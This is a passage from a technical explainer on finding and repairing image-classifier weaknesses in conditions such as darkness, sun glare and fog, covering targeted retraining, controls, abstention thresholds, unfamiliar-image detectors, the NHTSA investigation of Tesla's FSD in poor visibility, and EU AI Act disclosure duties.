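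Before collecting new images, the tester can check the existing ones for dusk scenes that the classifier gets right, which may reveal a narrower condition. If nearly all of these scenes have dry roads and most of the failures have wet ones, the next set should include both wet and dry roads at dusk and by day. Comparing these four groups can show whether the errors come from dusk, wet roads or their combination, which the original cluster could not show.

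The new images should also come from more than one camera and place. If the classifier still fails more often at dusk, matched photographs of the same signs by day and at dusk can show whether the signs explain the higher failure rate.

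## Does training data chosen from the findings repair the weakness?

If new photographs confirm that a classifier fails more often in direct sunlight, the obvious remedy is to train it on more sunlit images. Experiments with dark, dirty and badly exposed images suggest that training on images from the weak condition usually raises accuracy there, sometimes by about 20 percentage points. It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from choosing the right images rather than from adding more images of any kind, and whether the classifier gets worse in other conditions.

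### The repair loop

A team can organise the work as a loop:

1. Rank the conditions by excess errors, weighted by how harmful the errors are. In the invented road scenes, direct sunlight has 75 excess errors and darkness has 66. If an error in the dark is one and a half times as harmful, darkness comes first, with 99 against 75.
2. Check the class labels of the failure cases, because retraining cannot correct an error that exists only in the test labels.
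3. Count how many training images show the weak condition.
4. Obtain more images of it, and set some of them aside for testing.
5. Retrain the classifier.
6. Test the old and new classifiers on the images set aside.
7. Repeat the breakdown for every condition, then return to step 1.

Step 3 often explains the weakness, because ordinary collections contain very few dark images. Loh and Chan (2018), in *Getting to Know Low-light Images with The Exclusively Dark Dataset*, found that low-light images make up 0.03% of ImageNet, 0.23% of Microsoft COCO and 1.34% of PASCAL VOC. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues' annotators ticked "darker" for only 99 of 12,000 random ImageNet training images, and "brighter" for seven. With so little coverage, new images have a good chance of helping. If a tenth of the training images already show the weak condition, lost information or wrong labels are more likely causes.

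The old classifier needs testing on the fresh images too, because its original 18% error rate in sunlight may have been high by chance. If both classifiers get 15% of the new images wrong, retraining has not helped. The training and test images should come from different drives and places. Otherwise, the retrained classifier may do well by recognising signs it was trained on.

### A control for the extra images

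A larger training set usually improves a classifier, even if nobody chooses the images carefully. When Mishra and Lone added night images to their traffic-sign training set, for example, they also doubled its size. To separate the effect of the choice of images from the effect of the larger set, a team needs a control classifier trained on the original images plus the same number of new images chosen at random.

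Suppose the team adds 2,000 sunlit images and the error rate in sunlight falls from 18% to 9%. Adding 2,000 random images instead lowers it to 15%. More data therefore accounts for 3 points of the improvement, and choosing sunlit images accounts for the other 6. The control set of random images will include some sunlit ones (about 100, if they make up 5% of what the cameras record), and their effect counts as part of the benefit of random collection.

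The random images should come from the same cameras, period and annotators as the sunlit ones, and both classifiers should train for the same number of steps. Replacing some of the original images to keep the training set the same size is also valid, but it measures a different effect because the classifier also loses the images that were replaced.

Training also involves chance, since the network starts from random numbers and processes the images in random order. Zhang and colleagues repeated each of their repairs on Waterbirds ten times, and the accuracy on the weakest group had a standard deviation of 1.4 to 2.8 points, depending on the method. A difference of 2 points between single runs could easily be due to chance, so each training set needs several runs.

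### Dark images in place of bright ones

Loh and Chan's experiment from 2018 is old, and its accuracies are low by present standards, but it varied the training mix more systematically than most. They collected 7,363 low-light photographs of 12 kinds of object, a set they called ExDark, and took bright photographs of the same kinds from COCO. They then fine-tuned a ResNet-50, meaning that they continued the training of a network that had already learned from ImageNet. These are some of the results:

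| Bright training images | Dark training images | Accuracy on bright images | Accuracy on dark images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 62.8% | 43.2% |
| 2,700 | 300 | 63.3% | 48.9% |
| 2,400 | 600 | 62.2% | 52.8% |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | 61.2% | 58.5% |
| 300 | 2,700 | 55.4% | 62.3% |
| 0 | 3,000 | 46.3% | 62.6% |
| 0 | 1,500 | 40.5% | 55.5% |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 63.3% | 63.7% |

The first few hundred dark images helped most. Replacing all the bright images with dark ones raised accuracy in the dark by 19 points, and the first 600 replacements produced half of that gain. Those 600 replacements barely lowered accuracy on bright images, where the margin of error was about 2 points.

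The table also includes a control, in which adding 1,500 bright images to 1,500 dark ones raised accuracy in the dark by 3 points, while adding another 1,500 dark ones raised it by 7. Training on every suitable image in COCO, instead of only 3,000, raised accuracy in the dark from 43.2% to 50.8%. Replacing 600 of the 3,000 with dark images raised it slightly more, to 52.8%.

One classifier trained on 3,000 bright and 3,000 dark images did at least as well on both kinds as classifiers trained on 3,000 images of a single kind. Loh and Chan nevertheless conclude that bright and dark images need separate modelling, because a classifier trained on an even mix of 3,000 images did worse on each kind than the specialised ones. But the mix had only half as many images of each kind, and this mostly explains the worse results.

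Part of the gain may come from differences other than darkness, because the bright and dark images came from different collections. The COCO pictures contain more small and partly hidden objects, and a classifier trained on ExDark could also learn how ExDark photographs are typically framed. Day and night photographs from the same cameras and places would better isolate the effect of darkness.

### Varied lighting may help only on another test set

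In *HaGRID*, Kapitanov, Kvanchiani and colleagues (2022) changed the range of lighting without changing the number of images. Their collection has 554,800 pictures of people making 18 hand gestures. They built four training sets of 10,000 images per gesture, with mean pixel brightness limited to 100–150, 75–175, 50–200 or 5–235. The number of people in the pictures and their distances from the camera stayed similar.

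Training on wider ranges of brightness made little difference on HaGRID's own test set. The researchers then fine-tuned the same networks on OUHANDS, a separate collection of 3,000 gesture pictures, and tested them there. The networks first trained on the widest range of brightness did best. Varying the number of people had similar effects, while varying the distance from the camera mattered on both test sets.

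A single score for the HaGRID test set could hide an improvement on dark images. If 3% of the test images were very dark and accuracy on them rose by 10 points, the overall score would rise by only 0.3 points. A breakdown by brightness would have shown whether this happened. The experiment does show that a team can't judge the value of varied lighting from average performance on images like those it already has.

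### Finding real images of the condition

Photographing the condition deliberately gives the most control. For HaGRID, crowd workers took pictures of themselves, and the researchers sometimes varied the lighting they requested, from very dim to a bright light source. About 70% of the pictures passed a check that the worker had followed the instructions, and a little over 85% of those passed an ethical review, which removed pictures of children, for example. Annotators could not agree on the position of the hand in about 5% of the remaining pictures. At those rates, a team would need to collect almost 1,800 pictures to get 1,000 usable ones.

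Retrieving pictures from existing archives is cheaper. Loh and Chan found most of their dark pictures by searching photo sites for words such as "dark" and "nighttime", and added frames from films and their own photographs. Searching with a tagging model can cover larger archives, but many of the matches are false when the condition is rare. Suppose an archive holds a million images and 0.23% of them are dark, the same share as in COCO. A model that recognises 80% of the dark images and wrongly tags 2% of the others will return about 1,840 dark images and almost 20,000 that are not dark. People can remove the false matches by hand, or the team can accept only confident tags, but that favours obvious examples over difficult ones.

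Retrieved images can also introduce a confounder. If all the new night scenes come from one website and all the day scenes from the team's own camera, the classifier may learn to treat the two sources differently. Collecting night scenes from several sources, and some day scenes from the same sources, reduces this risk.

### Photographs with varied light and exposure

Baek and colleagues tested whether training on real camera variations works better than training on digital edits. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on the ImageNet pictures that they had photographed for the validation part of ImageNet-ES. For some versions, they replaced half of the training images with their photographs of the screen, leaving out those too distorted to recognise. Some versions also used two methods, AugMix and DeepAugment, that alter training images heavily. The accuracies were:

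| Training images | Original ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals with crops and flips | 85.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| Originals with heavy digital edits | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Half replaced by photographs | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| Half replaced, with heavy digital edits | 84.0% | 57.9% | 53.7% |

Each kind of training data helped mainly on test images of the same kind. Training on digitally edited images raised accuracy by 6 points on ImageNet-C, whose images are also digitally altered, but did not raise it on the real photographs. Training on photographs raised accuracy on new photographs by 6 points and made little difference on ImageNet-C. The number of training images stayed the same, so quantity does not explain these results.

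The test and training photographs showed different pictures, but they were taken in the same darkened room with the same television. Part of the 6-point gain may therefore come from the classifier adapting to that set-up, and the gain might be smaller with another camera or real objects.

In the same paper, however, a ResNet-50 whose original training included AugMix and DeepAugment scored 61.4% on the manually exposed photographs, compared with 50.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. With auto exposure, it scored 53.3%, compared with 32.2%. Heavy digital edits may therefore help a classifier with real photographs when they are part of its original training rather than a short adjustment afterwards. But that network had also learned from a larger collection of images, so the edits may not have caused its higher scores.

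### Editing existing images

Edited images are easy to make, and they keep their class labels unless the edit hides the object. In *Tolerate Failures of the Visual Camera With Robust Image Classifiers*, Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2023) used them to prepare traffic-sign classifiers for 13 kinds of camera failure, including rain, ice, dirt, noise and wrong brightness. They made 103 altered versions of every image in three collections of German, Belgian and Italian signs. They then trained AlexNet, InceptionV3 and MobileNetV2 on either the clean images alone or the clean and altered images together.

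The classifiers trained only on clean images handled brightness between 0.3 and 1.5 times the original, but their accuracy fell sharply outside that range. Training on altered images removed most of the loss in dark pictures. In very bright ones, the classifiers for Belgian and Italian signs still lost considerable accuracy, plausibly because of clipping. Ice was also difficult because it sometimes covered much of the sign, and accuracy on Italian signs fell as low as 89% for one version.

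To find out which edits mattered, the researchers trained MobileNetV2 on clean Italian signs plus one kind of failure at a time. Adding dirty images raised its lowest accuracy on dirty images from 74% to 96%. For almost every kind of failure, training on that same kind gave the largest improvement. This supports choosing training images from the error breakdown. However, the test was easier than real use because the training and test images had the same 36 dirt patterns laid over them, which the classifier could learn. Testing with new patterns would show whether it could handle other dirt.

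Accuracy on clean images also improved. Adding all the altered images to the training set cut errors on the 1,159 clean Italian test signs from 46 to 9. Atif and colleagues suggest that the new classifiers relied on a few strong features instead of many weak ones. A simpler explanation is that they had much more training, since the full set was 104 times as large as the clean one and the classifiers went through each set ten times. The two failures with the most versions of each picture were dirt (36) and broken lenses (15), and adding either one alone gave nearly the same gain on clean images. A control trained for equally long on clean images, with ordinary crops and shifts, would help decide between the explanations.

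None of the 13 edits reproduces the sun shining into the lens or a hard shadow across a sign. A team whose classifier fails in these conditions would need realistic simulations or real photographs of them.

### Learning the edit from examples

Some changes, such as falling snow, are hard to write as a formula. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* describes a way to learn them from images. A network *G*(*x*, δ) takes an image *x* and a setting δ, and produces a version of the image in the new condition. Changing δ can make the image darker, for instance. The classifier then trains on these versions with the original class labels.

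*Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020) tests this on CURE-TSR, a set of traffic sign images with difficulty levels from 0 to 5. A network, *G*, learned to make level 0 images look like level 2 images. The classifier trained on level 0 images and *G*'s altered versions of them, and was tested on levels 3 to 5. The paper reports better robustness to snow, fog, frost, haze and changes in brightness and contrast on CURE-TSR and ImageNet images.

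Testing at harder levels is a useful precaution because it shows whether the classifier has learned more than the exact changes in its training images. The paper also reports that a network that has learned one condition can be reused on other collections. A team could learn the effect of darkness from a collection with many night images and apply it to its own images of signs. The team would still need some examples of the condition, and *G* cannot add headlamps, reflections or sensor noise that those examples did not contain.

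### Generating new images

Text-to-image models can supply training images of rare combinations, such as the orange minivans in snow that Metzen and colleagues generated for testing. Errors in these images do more lasting damage in training than in testing. If 10% of the images generated for "minivan" show another vehicle, the classifier trains on wrong labels for 10% of them, in the scenes where the team wants to improve its accuracy.

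If the classifier being repaired is also used to remove bad pictures, it will keep the minivans it already recognises and discard many of the difficult ones, which would have been the most useful for training. A different, stronger classifier is a better filter, but people should still inspect a sample of what it accepts and rejects.

Generated pictures may also be too easy, as the orange minivans were for ConvNeXt-B, and training on more of them would probably do little to help the classifier with what made the real photographs difficult. The team should compare training on generated images with training on an equal number of real ones, where it can get them, and test both resulting classifiers only on real photographs, because a classifier could score well on generated images by learning the generator's artifacts.

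### Giving weak slices more weight

A team can also change how much its existing images count. Training normally minimises the average loss over all the images. With a weight *w<sub>i</sub>* for each image, it minimises:

Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w<sub>i</sub>* × loss<sub>*i*</sub> / Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w<sub>i</sub>*

If 5% of the training images are sunlit and each counts four times, their share of the total weight rises to (0.05 × 4)/(0.05 × 4 + 0.95), or about 17%. This weighting doesn't require collecting more images, but it adds no new scenes. With very few sunlit images, the classifier may memorise them.

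Zhang and colleagues used weights to repair an object detector's performance on bicycles. Their search had found that it often failed when a person partly hid the bicycle. They scored the bicycles in the COCO training set by how well they fitted that description, and gave the best-fitting images more weight through a method called GroupDRO, which concentrates training on groups with high losses. The results for all bicycles were:

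| Detector | Average precision | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 27.2 | 39.3 |
| Further training on all bicycle images | 28.6 | 41.1 |
| Further training with weights | 33.6 | 47.1 |

The middle row is a good control for extra training, which accounts for only 1.4 of the 6.4 points of added precision. A further control could give the same weights to randomly chosen bicycle images, to test whether the description mattered or the weighting method alone produced the gain. The results cover only bicycles, so they don't show whether the repair made the detector worse at finding other objects.

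### Does a better search lead to a better repair?

Zhang and colleagues also compared classifier repairs based on the slices that four search methods had found, measuring accuracy on the group where each repaired classifier did worst. One of the methods was FACTS, which strengthens a classifier's biases before searching so that the weak groups stand out. HiBug2 was not compared. In the CelebA test, the classifier had to recognise blond hair, which is linked with gender in the training images.

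| Search method | Precision@10, CelebA | Worst group, CelebA | Worst group, Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 0.90 | 82.7% | 89.8% |
| FACTS | 0.90 | 60.0% | 88.9% |
| LADDER | 0.85 | 87.8% | 89.6% |
| GH-ESD | 1.00 | 88.2% | 90.4% |

Domino and FACTS identified the weak groups in CelebA equally well by Precision@10, but the repairs based on their findings differed by 23 points. LADDER had the lowest precision and nearly the best repair. Precision@10 covers only the ten most typical images of a slice, while training uses more. A team that wants to repair a classifier should therefore choose a search method by the classifier's accuracy after retraining.

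The repair methods differed too. For LADDER, the researchers trained a separate classifier for each slice and combined the predictions. For the other three, they adjusted only the final part of the network, using images that fitted the discovered slices well and images that fitted them poorly. LADDER's good result may therefore be partly due to how it was retrained. On Waterbirds, the four results are too close to rank, given the variation between runs. The main comparison also leaves out results for the classifier before repair and for one retrained on random groups, so we can't tell from it how much the discovered slices helped.

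Konforti and colleagues leave repair to future work, but CB-SLICE can help identify what kind of images to add. For the 3s that their network misclassified as 2s, they propose training on more varied 3s. For the blond men, who were rare in the training data, the natural remedy would be to add more images of blond men. Adding more men or more blond people in general might not help.

### Gains in one condition can cause losses in another

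Youbi Idrissi and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet many times to look for side effects, changing only the random starting point and the strength of one kind of image edit. Stronger cropping made the network relatively better on unusual poses and partly visible objects but worse on unusual subcategories, such as rare breeds. Varying the colours helped with colour and brightness, and blurring the training images helped with texture and subcategory, but both hurt with pose.

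These effects are changes in the ratio of each condition's error rate to the overall error rate, so the ratio for pose may have risen only because the network made fewer errors elsewhere. To find where the network actually got worse, a team should compare the error rates themselves before and after retraining.

Training on one corruption can also make a network less robust to another. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin and colleagues (2019) found that training on images with added random noise made networks more robust to corruptions that change fine detail, such as noise, but less robust to those that change the picture broadly, such as fog and lower contrast. A team that adds noise to its training images to prepare for darkness should therefore test the classifier on fog as well.

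A small loss in a common condition can cancel a large gain in a rare one. Suppose that in the invented road scenes, adding sunlit images halves the error rate in sunlight but raises the rate in clear daylight from 3.0% to 3.4%. The control with random images lowers the daylight rate to 2.8%. If nothing changes in the other conditions, the errors are:

| Training set | Clear daylight (8,000 images) | Direct sunlight (500 images) | Total |
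|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 240 | 90 | 330 |
| With 2,000 random images | 224 | 75 | 299 |
| With 2,000 sunlit images | 272 | 45 | 317 |

The sunlit images prevent 45 errors in sunlight but cause 32 more in daylight, a net reduction of 13. A rise of 0.56 points in the daylight error rate would have cancelled the gain. The random images prevent 31 errors, so they are the better choice for this mix of conditions unless errors in sunlight are more harmful.

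In the northern winter described earlier, 10,000 images would include 5,000 in clear daylight and 1,000 in direct sunlight. At the same error rates, the classifier would make 330 errors with the original training set, 290 with the random images and 260 with the sunlit ones. The team should therefore weight the results by how common each condition will be in use before choosing a training set. It could also try a mixture of sunlit and ordinary images, since Loh and Chan's results suggest that adding images of a rare condition does little harm as long as images of the common conditions remain.

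A rise in the error rate from 3.0% to 3.4% could be due to chance, even with 8,000 images. Because both classifiers are tested on the same images, the team can use McNemar's test on the images that only one classifier gets right. If there are 100 such images, with 66 new errors and 34 corrected ones, the p-value is about 0.001. If there are 400, with 216 new errors and 184 corrected ones, it is about 0.11, and the team needs more daylight test images to tell whether the retrained classifier is worse.

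## What can be done when more training data does not help?

In the invented road scenes, 2,000 extra sunlit images halved the error rate in direct sunlight, from 18% to 9%. If another 2,000 lower it only to 8.5%, the decision to keep collecting depends on whether the failed images still contain enough information to identify the object.

### Is the image itself the limit?

One test is to show people the failure cases and ask them to choose from the classifier's list of classes. If they do much better than chance, the images contain useful information about the correct class. People should see both the original image and the smaller version the classifier receives. If they can read a sign only in the original, shrinking the image removed the detail, and a tighter crop may fix the problem without a new camera.

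Human failure is weaker evidence. In ImageNet-ES, Baek and colleagues found that some photographs taken at the best settings for a classifier were so bright that people would struggle to recognise the subject, while some taken at the worst settings were easier for people to interpret. They judged this from example pictures and did not measure how well people did, but it is a good reason to try several strong classifiers on the failure cases too. One lucky success should not count. If ten classifiers guess independently among 20 classes, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%.

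Another test is to plot the error rate against the number of training images from the weak condition. Such curves often follow roughly this formula:

*e*(*n*) = *e*<sub>∞</sub> + *a* × *n*<sup>−*b*</sup>

Here *n* is the number of images, *e*<sub>∞</sub> is the error rate that would remain with unlimited data, and *a* and *b* describe how fast the rest of the error falls as *n* grows. Suppose a classifier's error rate in the dark is 25% with 500 dark training images, 19% with 2,000 and 16% with 8,000. Each fourfold increase in images brings half the improvement of the previous one, so the curve levels off at 13%. A team that needs an error rate of 10% will not reach that rate by collecting more of the same images.

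A small change in the last error rate changes the estimate a lot. If that rate were 15% instead of 16%, the curve would level off at 7%, and if it were 17%, the curve would level off at 16%. Even with 2,000 test images, the 95% interval around a rate of 16% is about ±1.6 percentage points, so the team needs to test more training set sizes, with several training runs at each. A curve can also flatten because the network is too small, labels are wrong or the new images all resemble one another. If a larger network trained on the same images does better, the first network's size was partly responsible.

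If the classifier correctly labels another exposure of the same scene, the first photograph was the problem, as with many of the auto exposure pictures in ImageNet-ES. The team should then try brightening or darkening the failed photograph digitally. If that works, the team can fix the image processing without changing the camera settings. Otherwise, it should choose a new camera setting using some scenes and confirm that it works on others.

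### Data, capture or restriction?

The results of these tests show how much each remedy could achieve. Suppose the team examines the original classifier's 90 errors among the 500 sunlit test images:

| Result of the tests | Errors | Share of all sunlit images | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| People or other classifiers reliably get the same picture right | 27 | 5.4% | Training |
| Only another exposure of the scene works | 45 | 9.0% | Camera settings |
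| Nothing works | 18 | 3.6% | Another sensor, or restricted use |

Perfect training would lower the error rate from 18% to 12.6%. A perfect choice of exposure would lower it to 9% if it corrected the 45 errors in the second row and no others, and both together would lower it to 3.6%. These are best cases, since real remedies correct only some of the errors, and a new exposure may make the classifier get pictures wrong that it used to get right.

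A team with a maximum acceptable error rate can then apply this rule:

1. Collect more data if the errors that training could correct are numerous enough to reach the target and the learning curve is still falling.
2. Otherwise, change the exposure, lighting, lens or sensor if tests on new scenes show that this would reach the target, alone or with more training. Retrain on pictures from the new set-up, because they will differ from the old ones.
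3. If neither remedy reaches the target at an acceptable cost, restrict the classifier's use in that condition.

The errors that nothing corrected matter most for the third step. The 95% interval for their share is 2.3% to 5.6%, so a team with a 5% target could not yet be sure that training and exposure would be enough. If errors are dangerous, the restriction should start immediately and stay until a new test shows that another remedy has worked.

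### Adding another sensor

When better lighting or a cleaner lens is not enough, a different kind of sensor may record what an ordinary camera cannot. A thermal camera detects heat radiation and needs no visible light, but it may not show lettering that is the same temperature as the sign around it. Radar uses radio waves, which sunlight and fog barely affect. It can detect a vehicle ahead but cannot read a sign.

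The benefit of a second sensor depends on whether it fails in the same scenes as the camera. Suppose the camera system fails in 18% of sunlit scenes and the second sensor in 10%. If the failures are independent, both fail in 1.8% of scenes. If half of the second sensor's failures coincide with the camera's, both fail in 5%. When only one fails, the system still has to determine which one is right, so the team should break down the errors of the combined system rather than estimate them from separate tests of each sensor.

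### Declining to answer

A classifier can withhold its answer when its confidence is below a threshold, and a person can then label the image or take another photograph. The share of images it answers is its coverage. Suppose it makes 90 errors on 500 sunlit images, and 60 of those errors are among the 100 images on which it is least confident. If it withholds its answers on those 100, it makes 30 errors on the other 400, an error rate of 7.5% at 80% coverage. Withholding 100 answers at random would leave the error rate at about 18%.

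Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of an error compared with the cost of referring an image to a person. The last two columns give the total cost, measured in referrals:

| Policy in sunlight | Errors | Images declined | An error costs 5 referrals | An error costs 20 referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 90 | 0 | 450 | 1,800 |
| Decline the 100 least confident | 30 | 100 | 250 | 700 |
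| Decline every image | 0 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

The threshold is the best policy when errors are moderately serious, but when they are very serious, the classifier should not classify images taken in direct sunlight. The table counts every image sent to a person as correctly classified, but the person may not be able to identify the sign if clipping has erased it. In that case, the system needs a new photograph or a safe default, such as treating the sign as a stop sign.

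A confidence threshold chosen on daylight images may not work on dark ones. Qwen2-VL's confidence stayed high on the darkened food photographs, so a threshold of 80% would probably have let most of its errors through. The team should choose the threshold using images from the weak condition and check it on other images from that condition. It can also combine confidence with information from outside the picture, for example by having the classifier decline to answer whenever the sun's calculated position is in the frame.

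### Detecting unfamiliar images

Some detectors score how closely an image resembles the training data. Researchers have mostly tested them on objects outside the classifier's categories, such as a horse shown to a traffic-sign classifier, which has no correct label to give. But a stop sign in dim light still has a correct label, and the classifier may well give it.

Baek and colleagues tested five such detectors with EfficientNet-B0 on ImageNet-ES. The simplest, MSP, uses the classifier's highest class probability as its score. ODIN and ReAct build on MSP, while the newer ASH and ViM also use the network's internal representation of the image. The researchers first compared the scores from MSP, ODIN and ViM on ordinary Tiny-ImageNet pictures, pictures of textures that belong to none of the classes, and the ImageNet-ES photographs.

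The detectors separated the ordinary pictures from the textures clearly, but the scores for ImageNet-ES were spread across the whole range. This makes sense because some of those photographs look almost like the originals and others are nearly black or white. Rejecting all of them would discard many correct answers, and accepting all of them would let through many errors.

The researchers then used a more practical standard, under which a detector should accept an image if the classifier labels it correctly and reject it otherwise. ViM's scores for correct and incorrect answers still overlapped heavily, while MSP separated them better. Across the 54 combinations of room light and manual camera settings, the average MSP and ODIN scores tended to rise with accuracy, as they should. ViM's scores rose sharply as accuracy approached zero, so it accepted many of the photographs the classifier was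 least able to recognise.

MSP, ODIN and ReAct also consistently beat ViM and ASH at separating correct from incorrect answers within each setting. However, ViM did best on five collections of objects or textures outside the classifier's classes. Performance on unfamiliar objects is therefore a poor guide for a team choosing a detector to handle glare or darkness. MSP will still miss errors that the classifier makes confidently, because it relies on the classifier's own confidence.

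A simple check is to pair each failure case from the weak condition with a robust case from the same condition, and count how often the detector rates the failure case as less familiar. A detector that does this in half of the pairs is no better than chance, even if it distinguishes night from day perfectly.

### Handing over in time

A warning in a moving vehicle has to come early enough for someone to act on it. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 28 metres per second. Suppose a fog bank comes into view eight seconds before the car reaches it. If the system takes five seconds to recognise the fog and one more to sound an alarm, the driver has two seconds, or about 56 metres, to take over before the car enters the fog.

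A more sensitive detector can warn sooner, but it also gives more false alarms. Suppose severe glare occurs in 2% of driving minutes. If a detector gives an alarm in 90% of those minutes and in 3% of the others, 62% of its alarms are false. If the team makes it less sensitive, so that it gives an alarm in 70% of the minutes with severe glare and in 0.5% of the others, only 26% of its alarms are false, but the driver gets no warning in 30% of the minutes with severe glare. Fewer alarms can sometimes be safer, because drivers may learn to ignore an alarm that is usually wrong.

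### The US investigation of Tesla

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is investigating whether Full Self-Driving, a Tesla driver-assistance system, gives such warnings in time. The system uses cameras to detect what is on the road and controls the car under the driver's supervision. A crash can therefore result from a failure of detection, planning, warning or supervision, so the investigation is not a test of an image classifier.

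NHTSA opened the investigation on 17 October 2024 with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), which lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of them, a Tesla killed a pedestrian. By March 2026, the number of crashes had risen to nine. *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) relays a Reuters report that NHTSA had moved the case to an engineering analysis of 3.2 million vehicles, a step required before it can seek a recall. The agency was also examining six more crashes that might be related.

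The original question was whether Tesla's FSD responds appropriately to poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage, narrowed the possible defect to a failure to detect that the cameras are impaired and to warn the driver. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system either did not detect the problem or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

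Tesla began developing an update to its detection of poor visibility on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the regulator. According to NHTSA, Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This suggests that it would have made no difference to the other six. Tesla also told the agency that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

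On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said that a technique called "direct photon-counting" eliminates the loss of camera performance caused by glare. If the technique uses the sensor's signal before the image processor reduces it to 256 levels, it could preserve detail that the finished picture loses, but it could not recover detail where the sensor had reached its limit. There is little public evidence for judging the claim. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025), for example, records that Tesla requested confidentiality for one entire response, so no public version exists.

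In a letter to Tesla dated 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks for much of what a good error breakdown would contain. It requests the greatest distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. For two versions of the software that detects poor visibility, it asks for the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and misses, and of training and test examples with fog, glare or dust. It also asks how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility, alert the driver and disengage, and why Tesla changed one alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024.

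In the letter, NHTSA also asks whether some of Tesla's public statements match what FSD can do. For example, when someone wrote that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied that it "can operate in all conditions". Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but on 6 August NHTSA gave it more time for some of them (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The investigation was still open then.

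The nine crashes do not show how much more dangerous FSD is in poor visibility, because nobody has published how far the cars drove in each condition. Suppose there were also 90 comparable crashes in clear conditions. If 1% of the distance was in poor visibility, the crash rate there would be about ten times the rate in clear conditions. If 10% was in poor visibility, the rate there would be slightly lower than in clear conditions. The monthly mileage requested from Tesla in the letter is broken down by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by visibility, so those figures alone will not settle the question. The crashes can still reveal a defect in the warnings, because an alert that comes too late is a failure even if it is rare.

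### Excluding a condition and stating the limits

A team that cannot make the classifier reliable in a condition can exclude that condition from the operational design domain. The west-facing camera discussed earlier looks into low sun for a third of its working hours. Switching the classifier off during those hours would lower its error rate from 11% to 4%, but a person or another system would have to do its work then, so turning the camera to face north might be cheaper.

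Excluding a condition from the classifier's permitted use only works if someone can tell when the condition occurs. Low sun is easy to exclude, because a program can calculate when it will occur. Fog and a dirty lens require a detector, which may fail in the same way as the classifier. If an instruction manual tells users not to rely on the system in fog, they have to notice the fog and react in time.

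ISO 21448, the international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles, deals with hazards that arise even though no part has broken. It uses the term "triggering condition" for a specific condition in a driving scenario that sets off a hazardous reaction from the system. Low sun would be one if it clipped the highlights in the camera's image and so caused the system to miss a stop sign and drive on. Describing both the low sun and the system's weakness to clipping helps the team choose between changing the camera and restricting where the car drives.

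The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to tell users about the systems' limits. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured this. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy. Whether an image classifier counts as high-risk depends on what it is used for. These two articles do not apply directly to cars, which have their own EU approval rules.

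The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment to the EU AI Act had postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

Users of the invented road classifier could better judge when to trust it if they knew its error rate in each condition, with the interval and the number of test images, instead of just that it is "95.5% accurate". It would also help to define each condition, name the camera, and explain what the system does when it detects a condition in which it should not be used.
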